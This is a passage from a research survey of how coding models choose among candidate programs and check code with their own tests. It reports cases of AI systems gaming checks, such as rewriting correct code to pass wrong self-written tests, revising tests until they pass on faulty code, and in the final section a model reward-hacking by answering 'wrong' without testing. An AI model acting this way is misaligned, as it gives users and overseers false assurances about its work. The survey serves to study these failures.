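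Grouping still picks the wrong behaviour when most of the attempts misread the task in the same way. Cho and colleagues reduce this risk by first discarding programs that fail the examples published with the task. Their method recovers about 60% of the possible gain on two benchmarks, but this result does not purely measure what a model can do alone, because the examples are an external oracle that the agent neither wrote nor can change.

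### Counting tests, and multiplying them

A model can also write tests, run every program on all of them, and submit the program that passes the most. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with having the model judge its programs without running tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini attempted 203 hard LiveCodeBench problems in eight rounds of two programs each, carrying notes on earlier failures into later rounds. Without test runs, accuracy was 11.8 percentage points below perfect selection for o4-mini and 16.3 below for o3. Running their own tests reduced the gaps to 4.9 and 3.5 points. o3's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 71.9% even though perfect selection fell from 77.8% to 75.4%, so the improvement came from better selection rather than a better set of programs.

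Simple counting trusts every test equally. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, proposed a rule that also considers how many programs pass the same tests. One model writes both the programs and the tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same ones. A group's score is

$$\text{score} = (\text{programs in the group}) \times (\text{tests they pass}),$$

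and the rule submits any program from the group with the highest score. In the paper's small example, two programs both pass tests 1, 2 and 3, and a third program passes tests 2, 3, 4 and 5. The pair scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the single program 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT picks one of the pair. Simple counting would have picked the third program.

CodeT assumes that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same tests by chance. The second assumption can fail for the meeting-room function. Suppose a model writes ten programs and ten tests, and all the tests use back-to-back meetings. Six of the programs and six of the tests count a meeting's end time as part of the meeting, and the other four of each correctly leave it out. The six wrong programs pass the six wrong tests and together score 36. The four right programs pass the four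 right tests and together score 16, so CodeT submits a wrong program. If six of each were right and four wrong, the right group would win by the same margin.

| Wrong programs (of 10) | Wrong tests (of 10) | Score of wrong group | Score of right group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 24 |

The first and second rows have the same scores, 36 for one group and 16 for the other, so the scores can't distinguish them. With 100 programs and 100 tests in the same proportions, the scores would be 3,600 and 1,600. These would only measure more precisely how often the model misreads the rule, though they look like much stronger evidence. Agreement shows which reading the model favours. It is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the model usually reads such tasks correctly, or that its mistakes differ from one another.

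In the last row, most programs are wrong but most tests are right, and the two groups tie. Adding one easy test that every program passes, such as one with an empty list, puts the wrong group ahead by 6 × 5 = 30 to 4 × 7 = 28. Each easy test raises a group's score by the number of programs in it, so the larger group gains more.

CodeT worked well with the models of its time. It raised the HumanEval success rate of code-davinci-002, a version of Codex, from 47.0% to 65.8%. Perfect selection from 100 programs would have reached 92.1%, and AlphaCode-style grouping on the same test inputs reached 55.1%. With CodeGen-Mono-16B, grouping did slightly worse than a random pick (27.3% against 29.7%), while CodeT reached 36.7%.

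CodeT's advantage over simple counting is smaller and depends on the model. Galanti and colleagues compared the two rules on the same programs and tests, using 50 attempts per task from the Qwen2.5-Coder models. On MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python exercises, CodeT did better by 6.08 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3.70 points at 3 billion and 3.44 at 7 billion. At 14 and 32 billion, the differences were 1.32 and 0.79 points, too small to distinguish from zero. CodeT showed no clear gain on HumanEval+ at any size, and simple counting sometimes did better on LiveCodeBench. A plausible explanation for the smaller gains in larger models is that they write fewer bad tests, which leaves CodeT less to correct, but the experiment doesn't test this.

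### Several rules, one estimate

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, show that these rules are different ways of estimating the probability the model assigns to a program being correct. AlphaCode and MBR-Exec use the share of the model's other programs that behave the same way. Counting uses the share of the model's tests that the program passes. CodeT multiplies the two estimates. In the meeting-room example, both estimates are 0.6 for the wrong behaviour and 0.4 for the right one, so CodeT scores them 0.36 and 0.16.

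If a model's programs and tests reflected exactly the same beliefs, the two estimates would always match, apart from sampling noise. In the experiments the estimates differed, and test counting consistently beat MBR-Exec. Even a match would not guarantee correctness, since the two estimates match perfectly in the meeting-room example and the rule still picks a wrong program. Menet and colleagues state that their results hold relative to what the model has learned, and they derive a limit that an ambiguous task description places on any use of such feedback.

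Their main theoretical result concerns how strictly to compare programs. They define the similarity of two programs as

$$\text{sim}_s = (\text{share of tests on which the two programs have the same outcome})^s.$$

With s = 1, two programs that agree on 90% of tests have a similarity of 0.9. As s grows, the similarity of any two programs that differ on even one test falls towards 0, so rules that require exact agreement, such as AlphaCode's, correspond to a very large s.

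Exact equivalence is hard to estimate from a few tests. Suppose two programs agree on a share μ of all the tests the model might write, and the model draws m of them. The partial score is the share of the m tests on which the programs agree. Its average is μ and its variance μ(1 − μ)/m. The exact score is 1 if they agree on all m tests and 0 otherwise, so its average is μ^m and its variance μ^m(1 − μ^m). If one measures signal to noise as the squared average divided by the variance, the two ratios are

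$$\text{partial: } \frac{m\mu}{1-\mu}, \qquad \text{exact: } \frac{\mu^m}{1-\mu^m}.$$

For μ = 0.8 and ten tests, the partial score's ratio is 40 and the exact score's is 0.12. The partial score will usually be between 0.7 and 0.9, while the exact score will be 1 about one time in nine and 0 otherwise. Menet and colleagues prove that, with m tests, the partial score's ratio is always at least m² times the exact score's, or 100 times for ten tests.

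The signal-to-noise ratio has a serious limitation as a guide to selection because its "signal" is the size of the average score, not the difference between the scores of correct and wrong programs. A rule that gave every program 0.9 would have no noise, but it would not separate correct programs from wrong ones. The exact version of counting, which gives credit for a test suite only if the program passes all of it, ranked programs slightly better than the partial-credit version. On LeetCode problems with ten suites per task, its rank correlation with true correctness was 0.815, against 0.757 for partial credit, although its signal-to-noise ratio was 7, against 494.

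Partial credit still tends to choose better programs. With GPT-OSS-120B on a set of quantum programming tasks, counting with partial credit selected a correct program 54.1% of the time, compared with 48.5% for exact counting and 42.0% for a random pick. One likely reason is that under exact counting, a single bad test makes every correct program fail the whole suite, while partial credit limits the damage to that one test. For MBR-Exec on the same tasks, partial similarity made no real difference (47.1% against 47.7%).

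Partial similarity doesn't solve the problem of a shared misreading either. Suppose only one test in ten involves back-to-back meetings, so right and wrong programs agree on the other nine. If six programs are wrong and four are right, exact grouping scores the wrong behaviour 0.6 and the right one 0.4, while partial similarity scores them 0.96 and 0.94. The wrong behaviour still wins, and the only test that distinguishes the two has almost no effect on the scores.

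### Reading the attempts

A model can also read its programs and pick the one it judges best. Small models do this badly. Cho and colleagues asked seven models with 4 to 20 billion parameters to pick the best of ten of their own programs. On HumanEval+, this raised the average success rate from 75.4% to 76.1%, while CodeT reached 79.3% and perfect selection would have reached 87.3%. In 5 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the model's pick was worse than a random one. GPT-5.4 nano did much better when it compared its own patches in pairs, with a recovered share of 69%.

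Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, try to get more information out of each comparison. Ordinary judges give each attempt a whole-number score, and in about 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that agents carry out on a command line, both attempts got the same score. But before a model writes down a score, it assigns a probability to every possible one. Kwok and colleagues use the average of the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities:

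$$R = \sum_{g} p(\text{score } g) \times g.$$

A judge that is torn between 4 and 5 then gives 4.5 or 4.7 instead of rounding to 5. They average R over repeated readings and over three criteria (whether the attempt meets the specification, whether its output has the right format, and whether the logs show errors), and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. Attempt i then beats attempt j with probability

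$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}.$$

Comparing every pair of 20 attempts takes 190 comparisons. To use fewer, the method first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours, so that each appears once in first position and once in second. The best few become "pivots", and the method then compares every attempt only with those. With three pivots, the total is 74 comparisons. The attempt with the highest average probability of winning becomes the final answer.

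In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. Both attempts produced a faster query, but only the correct one ran the original query to completion, which took five minutes, and compared the two outputs. Over 100 readings, a judge using whole scores from 1 to 5 preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With the weighted average on the same scale, it preferred the correct attempt 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. On a 20-point scale, it preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Settling the 88 ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices in total, so the weighted average captured useful information that the whole scores missed, though it was far from conclusive.

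The judge in these experiments saw the full record of each attempt, including commands and their output. In the database example, the decisive evidence was that only one of the two agents had run a proper check. A judge that saw only the final programs would have had to work out for itself whether the two queries were equivalent.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, by Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), replaces the overall verdict with a checklist. An agent explores the repository before seeing any patch and writes a list of criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. They cover whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch does what the issue asks, whether it avoids tricks such as weakening tests, and whether it is likely to run properly. A judge then marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), without running any code, and the patch's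 score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A rubric for the meeting-room function might give weight 3 to "back-to-back meetings can share a room", 2 to "no unrelated files change" and 1 to "an empty list gives 0". The program that counts end times would fail the first criterion and score 3/6, or 0.5, while a correct program would score 1. If whoever wrote the rubric misread the rule and reversed the first criterion, the two scores would be swapped.

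On SWE-bench Verified, with 16 patches per task from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the rubrics selected a correct patch for 54.2% of tasks. Selection with agent-written tests reached 49.0% and random selection 39.6%, while perfect selection would have reached 65.6%. A crude rule, choosing the patch whose text was most similar to the other 15, reached 47.6%, only 1.4 percentage points below the tests.

Rubrics can also be too strict. Some patches from another model, Qwen3-32B, passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on their rubrics. GPT-5 judged that 54% of the criteria these patches failed pointed to something useful, such as a missed edge case, and that the other 46% were redundant, mistaken or too specific about how to fix the bug. GPT-5 had also done the original grading, so its judgment is not an independent check.

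### The author as chooser

These results don't all show a model recognising its own correct programs. In the rubric experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the rubrics and the competing tests, and GPT-5 graded the patches against the rubrics. In the pairwise experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among attempts by other models. The table gives success rates for several rules and shows which models wrote the attempts and which chose among them.

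| Rule and tasks | Author of attempts | Chooser | Average attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect selection | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT, MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | same model | 69.6% | 77.5% | 87.3% | 45% |
| CodeT, BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | same model | 47.9% | 56.2% | 76.9% | 29% |
| Counting with partial credit, quantum programming | Qwen3-235B | same model | 52.7% | 63.2% | 67.8% | 69% |
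| Agent-written tests, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 49.0% | 65.6% | 36% |
| Rubrics, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, SWE-bench Verified | three models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |

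The pools differ too much for the table to rank the rules, but it gives no sign that an outside chooser is enough to close the gap. LLM-as-a-Verifier has the table's highest success rate on SWE-bench Verified, 78.2%, but also the smallest recovered share. Its pool held one patch each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Always submitting Claude's patch would have scored 76.8%, so the selection added 1.4 points, or seven tasks out of 500, which is well within the errors of the hidden tests.

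Galanti and colleagues studied what limits selection when a model writes its own tests. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B up to 500 attempts per task and recorded which tests each program passed. A rule that uses only these results cannot distinguish between two programs with the same pattern of passes and failures. If no test includes back-to-back meetings, for example, the right and wrong meeting-room programs can have the same pattern. The researchers then used the hidden tests to find the best choice possible under any such rule.

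| Tasks | CodeT | Best possible use of the test results | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% | 80.3% |

On BigCodeBench, where programs use many different software libraries, CodeT falls 25.6 points short of perfect selection. A better rule could recover at most 7.0 of these points, because for the other 18.6 the model's tests don't separate correct programs from wrong ones. With 50 attempts, choosing by some of the benchmark's own tests instead of the model's raised the success rate from 56.2% to 67.8%. This comparison favors the benchmark's tests, because the hidden tests used to measure success come from the same set.

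Having a stronger model write the tests helped little. When Galanti and colleagues kept the 7B model's programs but replaced its tests with the 32B model's, CodeT's success rate changed by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+. The larger model's tests apparently left out much of the same behaviour as the smaller model's. Both models come from the same family, so tests from a different family might work better.

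## Are an agent's own tests a sound check on its code?

An agent that fixes a bug usually has a single candidate program and a few tests that it wrote for that program. If all the tests pass, it reports success. Testers would call this check sound if no wrong program ever passed it.

A self-written test can let a fault through in three ways. It can expect the wrong output, such as 2 rooms instead of 1 for two back-to-back meetings. It can use an input that never reaches the fault, such as two meetings an hour apart. Or it can run the program, even on the back-to-back meetings, without checking the result. A correct program still passes the second and third kinds of test, but it fails a test that expects the wrong output. An agent that trusts that test may then break working code.

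### Writing tests with the code in view

Agents often write their tests after the program, with the program still in the conversation. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the harm this does. They used five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) and three collections of Python tasks: HumanEval+, BigCodeBench and MBPP, which has 974 introductory exercises.

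To get faulty programs, the researchers first had each model write ten programs per task from the description alone, then ran them on the benchmark's tests. They kept programs that gave a wrong output on at least one test and excluded any that crashed. They dropped programs that failed more than half the tests, since almost any test would expose those faults. If several programs for a task remained, they used the one that failed the fewest tests.

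The same model then wrote tests in two settings. The first imitated an ordinary coding session: the conversation contained the request, the faulty program as the model's own answer, and a follow-up asking for unit tests. In the second, the model started a new session and saw only the task description, as if it were writing tests before any code existed. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. All five models did worse with the code in the conversation, with drops ranging from 7.9 percentage points (Llama) to 17.7 (GPT-4.1-mini).

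Models seem to make little use of the description once they can see the code. In new sessions, adding the faulty program to the description lowered fault detection by 13.2 points on average, and replacing the description with the program lowered it by 15.1. The 1.9-point difference was not statistically significant for any model. On MBPP, even tests written from three deliberately weakened versions of each description detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the full description plus the code.

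Konstantinou and colleagues also tried three prompting methods to improve the tests. The model first summarised the code, or reasoned step by step about the expected behaviour (chain of thought), or drafted tests and then answered questions designed to expose mistakes in them (chain of verification). With all three methods, tests written with the code in view still had a detection rate roughly 13 to 16 points lower than tests written from the description alone. Chain of verification led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but these still detected fewer faults.

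To find out why, the researchers also counted how often a test triggered a fault, meaning that the faulty program and the reference gave different outputs on the test's input, regardless of the test's expected output. Tests written from the description alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. So the tests written with the code in view triggered many faults, but most likely missed them because their expected outputs were wrong. The share of lines that the tests ran, which many teams use to measure test quality, doesn't explain the gap, because it was between 95% and 99% for every model under both arrangements.

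Even the better arrangement missed three faults in four, partly because the researchers picked faults that are hard to expose, and probably partly because a model that misreads a description once tends to misread it again. The tasks are small, self-contained functions, and none of the five models was among the strongest available in 2026. A stronger model might rely less on its own code when it writes tests, and an agent in a real repository can consult documentation and existing tests. Still, starting a new session takes very little effort, and here it nearly doubled the number of faults found.

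### Tests that hold a fault in place

Projects often keep tests as regression tests after the session that produced them. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied what happens when the code is already wrong at that point. They took 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries, and introduced small artificial faults into the code, such as swapping one comparison operator for another. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a language model could write a test that caught it.

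Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, and wrote a test for the changed lines. It had up to six turns to revise the test until it passed. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty code and the version without the fault.

| Faulty code | Code without the fault | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
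| fails | passes | reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| passes | fails | enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| passes | passes | doesn't distinguish the versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| fails | fails | invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

A fault-enforcing test passes only until someone fixes the bug. In one SciPy example, an artificial fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The generated test required such a call to raise an error.

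The procedure partly explains why so many more tests enforced a fault than revealed one. The model had to keep revising each test until it passed on the faulty code, and a test that passes on the faulty code cannot reveal the fault. The few tests that did reveal a fault were those still failing after six turns. Charoosaei and colleagues took this rule from existing test generators, which would have discarded those failing tests. An agent that keeps editing a test until it passes follows the same rule, and may discard its best evidence of a bug.

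The researchers then put each fault into later versions of the project and ran its test again. Between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault after up to 49 further pull requests. Most of the others dropped out because somebody had rewritten the relevant code. The developers' own tests caught the fault at some point in 36% of the SciPy cases, 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases. In this simulation nobody reads the generated tests or reports a bug, so the persistence figures show only that the errors in such tests don't go away on their own. The faults are also artificial, and one fairly small model wrote all the generated tests.

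### What agents' tests check in real projects

These experiments concern tests that at least compare something with an expected result. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined whether agents' tests do so. They collected 86,156 sets of changes to test files from pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub, and searched the added lines for assertions. In 80.2% of these sets, they found no assertions or only weak ones, such as a check that a result exists.

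The 80% figure overstates the problem. An edit to an existing test file may contain no assertion because the assertions are already elsewhere in the file. New files are a fairer measure, and the share of them with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also opened 65% of the pull requests, so it dominates the overall figure. Banik and colleagues also count plain true-or-false assertions as weak, although such an assertion fully checks the result of a function that returns true or false. The data end in July 2025, and agents have changed a lot since then.

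A check counts as strong in this classification if it compares a value, tests for a particular error or does something similar, even if the expected value is wrong. A test that wrongly expects 2 for the back-to-back meetings would count as strong.

### From single tests to whole suites

A single wrong expected output makes a test suite reject every correct program, so suites are much less reliable than their individual tests. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. A controller repeats a short cycle, called a scan, in which it reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. A test that an agent writes for its own controller program lists the inputs for a series of scans and the outputs expected after each one.

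In a pilot with 24 tasks and eight models, the researchers took 138 test suites that the models had written for their own code and ran them on reference programs that engineers had reviewed. The predicted outputs matched the reference on 83.88% of the scans, but only 54.35% of the suites accepted the reference in every case, so the rest would have rejected a correct program.

The errors evidently cluster in certain suites, since more suites were free of errors than chance would predict. The suites averaged about 19 scans each, so if the errors had fallen at random, only 0.8388^19, or roughly 4%, of the suites would have had none. One likely reason for the clustering is that controller programs carry information from one scan to the next, so a model that misunderstands a rule will get several scans in a row wrong.

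A test suite must reject faulty programs as well as accept the reference. The researchers made 50 small faulty changes to the reference programs. Suites that accepted the reference rejected the faulty version in 99 of 135 cases (73%). But only 43 of the 192 suites the models should have produced, including unusable ones, both accepted the reference and caught at least one fault. That count is a little unfair to the models because the faulty changes covered only 18 of the 24 tasks.

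The test suites that models write for ordinary Python problems also often contain errors. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models write ten tests for each HumanEval problem. GPT-4o's expected outputs were right 90% of the time, but every expected output in a suite was right for only 59% of the problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the weakest of the four, the figures were 85% and 45%.

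Their results also let us calculate how likely a program is to be correct when it passes or fails the agent's own tests. The table shows this for GPT-4o's programs, counting a program as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests.

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, among all programs | 88% | 46% |
| Correct, among programs that passed the model's tests | 96% | 86% |
| Correct, among programs that failed the model's tests | 77% | 38% |

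Programs that passed the model's own tests were more likely to be correct, especially on the harder LiveCodeBench problems, where passing raised the chance from 46% to 86%. Failing was only weak evidence of a bug, since most of the HumanEval+ programs that failed were correct. The tests also rejected 70% of the correct LiveCodeBench programs, and only 16% of all LiveCodeBench programs passed.

These suites let through only 20% of the wrong programs on HumanEval+ and 4% on LiveCodeBench, which seems to conflict with the 75% or more of faults that went undetected in Konstantinou's experiment. The results differ for at least two reasons. Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose faults that few tests expose. They also counted only tests that the reference solution passes, whereas here any failing test counts as a rejection, even if its expected output is wrong. A suite that rejects 70%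 of correct programs will therefore reject many wrong ones by accident.

### Repairing code to satisfy a wrong test

A wrong rejection does little harm if the agent notices that the test is wrong. Suppose an agent has written a correct meeting-room function and a test that expects 2 rooms for back-to-back meetings. The function correctly returns 1, so the test fails. The agent can correct the test, or it can change $t < e_i$ to $t \le e_i$ in the function. Both edits make the test pass, but the second breaks the function.

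Chen, Tao and colleagues compared how well a model repaired its programs on HumanEval+ using the benchmark's tests and using its own. When a program failed a test, the model saw the input, the expected output and the actual output, and revised the program. The table gives success rates before repair and after up to two rounds with each set of tests.

| Model | Before repair | Repaired with the benchmark's tests | Repaired with its own tests |
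|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

Every model scored higher after revising its code with the benchmark's tests and lower after revising it with its own. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the benchmark's tests, because tests from the same source also scored the result, but that cannot explain why the models' own tests lowered their scores. The models could evidently repair code, but with their own tests they often changed code that was already correct.

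Feedback did less harm when it left out the expected output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with a success rate of 86.6% when it learned only that its program had failed, compared with 79.3% when it also saw the expected output. On LiveCodeBench, telling GPT-4o only that its program had failed raised its success rate from 46.0% to 49.1%, probably because most of the programs it was told to fix there were wrong. None of the other three models improved.

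Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried leaving out the verdict. They gave the model a test input and the values of the program's variables at each stage of the run, and it had to judge whether anything was wrong. After two rounds, all four models improved by 0.5 to 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 1.8 points on HumanEval+.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones make the same mistake. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 write short functions from brief requests that left some rules unstated. One function turns a number of seconds into text, and the unstated rule is to omit any unit that is zero, so an hour should give "1h". The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the request alone required "1h 0m 0s". The repair step edited the programs to produce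 that output, and none ended up correct. Over the six tasks in this part of the study, tests written without the rules caught 40 of 42 faulty programs, as many as tests written with them. But tests written without the rules could direct the repair to the wrong answer, and after repair 78% of the programs were correct, compared with 96% when the tests were written with the rules.

### When self-written tests help

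Self-written tests are more useful for choosing among programs than for guiding repairs. A wrong test that every program fails doesn't change their ranking, and no program gets edited to satisfy it. The main experiment on industrial controllers used 301 tasks and the same eight models. Each model wrote its tests first, then wrote five programs in a separate session without seeing the tests. Chen, Hu and colleagues compared submitting the program that did best on the tests with submitting the first one that compiled. Using the tests raised the success rate from 81.69% to 83.31%. Out of 2,408 cases, it replaced a wrong program with a correct one 49 times and a correct program with a wrong one 10 times. Perfect selection would have reached about 86.4%, so the tests achieved about a third of the possible gain while increasing token use by 53%.

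Much larger gains are possible when somebody else supplies the tests. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) let three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, regenerate a program up to five times until it passed all the tests. Success rates rose by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval and by 8 to 20 on BigCodeBench, with the weakest models gaining most. Extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement, because regenerating without tests, whenever an estimate of the model's uncertainty was high, lowered the HumanEval results by 3 to 10 points. If the same tests also scored the final programs, as seems likely, the result is close to pass@5. The experiment measures the value of external tests, and an agent's own tests would probably achieve much less.

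It is more useful to ask where an agent gets the expected outputs for its tests. Haeri and Ghelichi studied this with eight small functions, such as one that limits a number to a given range. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs from short requests, and 30 were faulty, mostly because they mishandled an input that the request didn't mention. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code, and the failing tests guided one round of repair. Haeri and Ghelichi used a hidden, hand-written test suite to judge which programs were correct.

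| What the model received for writing tests | Faulty programs caught | Programs correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| the request | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| the request, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| the request, and an instruction to test invalid and extreme inputs | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| the request and a list of rules, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 | 100% |

The rules helped because of their content, and their format hardly mattered. When the same rules were written as an ordinary paragraph, the tests caught 27 of the 30 faulty programs. When the model received only the request and had to break the task into separate behaviours before writing tests, its tests caught 2. The advantage over the third row of the table was smaller for other companies' models but still substantial, with 28 points for GPT-5.3-codex and 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on a slightly larger set of tasks.

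Rules also reduced false rejections. On three functions with trickier behaviour, tests written without the rules wrongly rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written with them never did. One of these functions converts a positive number into a spreadsheet column name. When told to try extreme inputs, the model wrote a test that required an error for 0, but the reference returns an empty string. The specification covers only positive numbers, so a correct program could do either.

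Unsurprisingly, a model tests a rule better when it is given the rule. The models that wrote the programs never saw the list, so the tests also gave them new information. In effect, the model writes the test but the expected output comes from outside, so the test is partly an external oracle. This fits the cases where the method gained nothing. On HumanEval+, where the descriptions are fairly complete, the advantage disappeared. On eight tasks whose difficulty lay in the algorithm, Haeri and Ghelichi found no faults in 45 programs, so there was nothing for better tests to catch.

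Even a correct rule doesn't guarantee a useful test. For a function that splits a list into chunks, one rule said that the chunk size must be at least 1. The model tested a size of 0, which already raised an error, so its test missed a program that wrongly accepted −1. The set of rules also has to be reasonably complete. Without the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught 6 faulty programs instead of 30. When the model drafted the rules itself from the request, it recovered only part of the benefit, because it restated the ordinary cases and left out the ones that the request didn't mention.

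## Can a model find the fault in a finished program?

Suppose a model receives the finished meeting-room function, without tests, and has to decide whether it works. If the model reports that the program returns 2 for meetings from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11, anyone who knows the rule about end times can run the program and confirm the fault. One such counterexample proves the program wrong. If the model finds none, the program may still be wrong, just as it may be after passing a test suite.

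If a model searches for an input that breaks a program and finds none, that is some evidence that the program is correct, and the evidence is stronger when the model is better at finding faults. No legal input breaks a correct program, so accepting every program the model fails to break causes no false rejections, and the false acceptance rate is the share of faulty programs that survive the search. The earlier formula for accepted programs then gives the chance that an unbroken program is correct. Suppose a third of the programs are correct, and consider two success rates from real models. If the model breaks 92% of the faulty programs, 86% of the unbroken ones are correct. If it breaks only 22%, the figure is 39%, slightly above the one third that were correct before the search.

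### Judging 900 contest programs

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called USACO-Judge from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. It contains 900 C++ programs that five language models and five human competitors wrote for 39 problems. A third of the programs are correct, so a judge that always answered "wrong" would score 67%. The easy tier has 270 programs from the two lower divisions, and the hard tier has 630 from the upper divisions and the Open contest.

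The model receives the problem statement and the program, but not the official tests or a reference solution. It gives a verdict and, if it suspects a fault, writes a short script that prints one input. A separate system checks that the input is legal and runs both the program and a reference solution on it. The table shows how often the verdicts were right and for how many faulty programs the models found an input that exposed the fault. The models in the upper rows answered in a single response without running anything, while those marked "with tools" could run code.

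| Model | Verdict accuracy, easy / hard | Faulty programs broken, easy / hard | Correct programs accepted, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "wrong" | 66.7% / 66.7% | 0% / 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4% / 64.6% | 32.0% / 21.7% | 24.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% / 66.9% | 33.9% / 36.8% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.7% / 82.9% | 84.9% / 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% / 82.4% | 94.5% / 87.6% | 67.6% |
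| GPT-5.5 | 94.4% / 90.8% | 90.7% / 92.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with tools | 85.6% / 65.3% | 79.4% / 45.9% | 61.4% |
| ARBITER, with tools | 94.2% / 84.5% | 96.6% / 79.4% | 67.3% |

On the hard tier, the verdicts of the two weakest models are about as informative as always giving the same answer. GPT-5.5 does far better, and most of its errors are on correct programs: it failed to accept about a fifth of them, but accepted only about 4% of the faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.8 broke nearly nine in ten faulty programs but accepted only two thirds of the correct ones. Deng and colleagues didn't give either model tools, which might have helped.

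A model can also correctly call a program wrong without being able to find the fault. The harder part of UOJ-Bench, the second collection the researchers used, consists of 1,046 programs that passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, without tools, called 87.6% of these programs wrong but found an input that broke the program for only 10.9%. Because every program in the collection is faulty, a model that tends to reject programs will appear skilled at judging them. GPT-5.5 broke 77.0% of the 1,046 programs, which is impressive because the standard tests had missed their faults.

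### Rewarding the evidence

ARBITER is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B trained further on this task with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Tools raised the original model's average verdict accuracy on USACO-Judge from 65.1% to 71.41%, and the training raised it to 87.41%. Across USACO-Judge and UOJ-Bench, the share of faulty programs the model broke rose from 40.61% to 62.67%.

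The choice of reward mattered a great deal. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for a correct verdict. The reward rose steadily, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the model's tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could earn most of the reward by answering "wrong" without testing anything.

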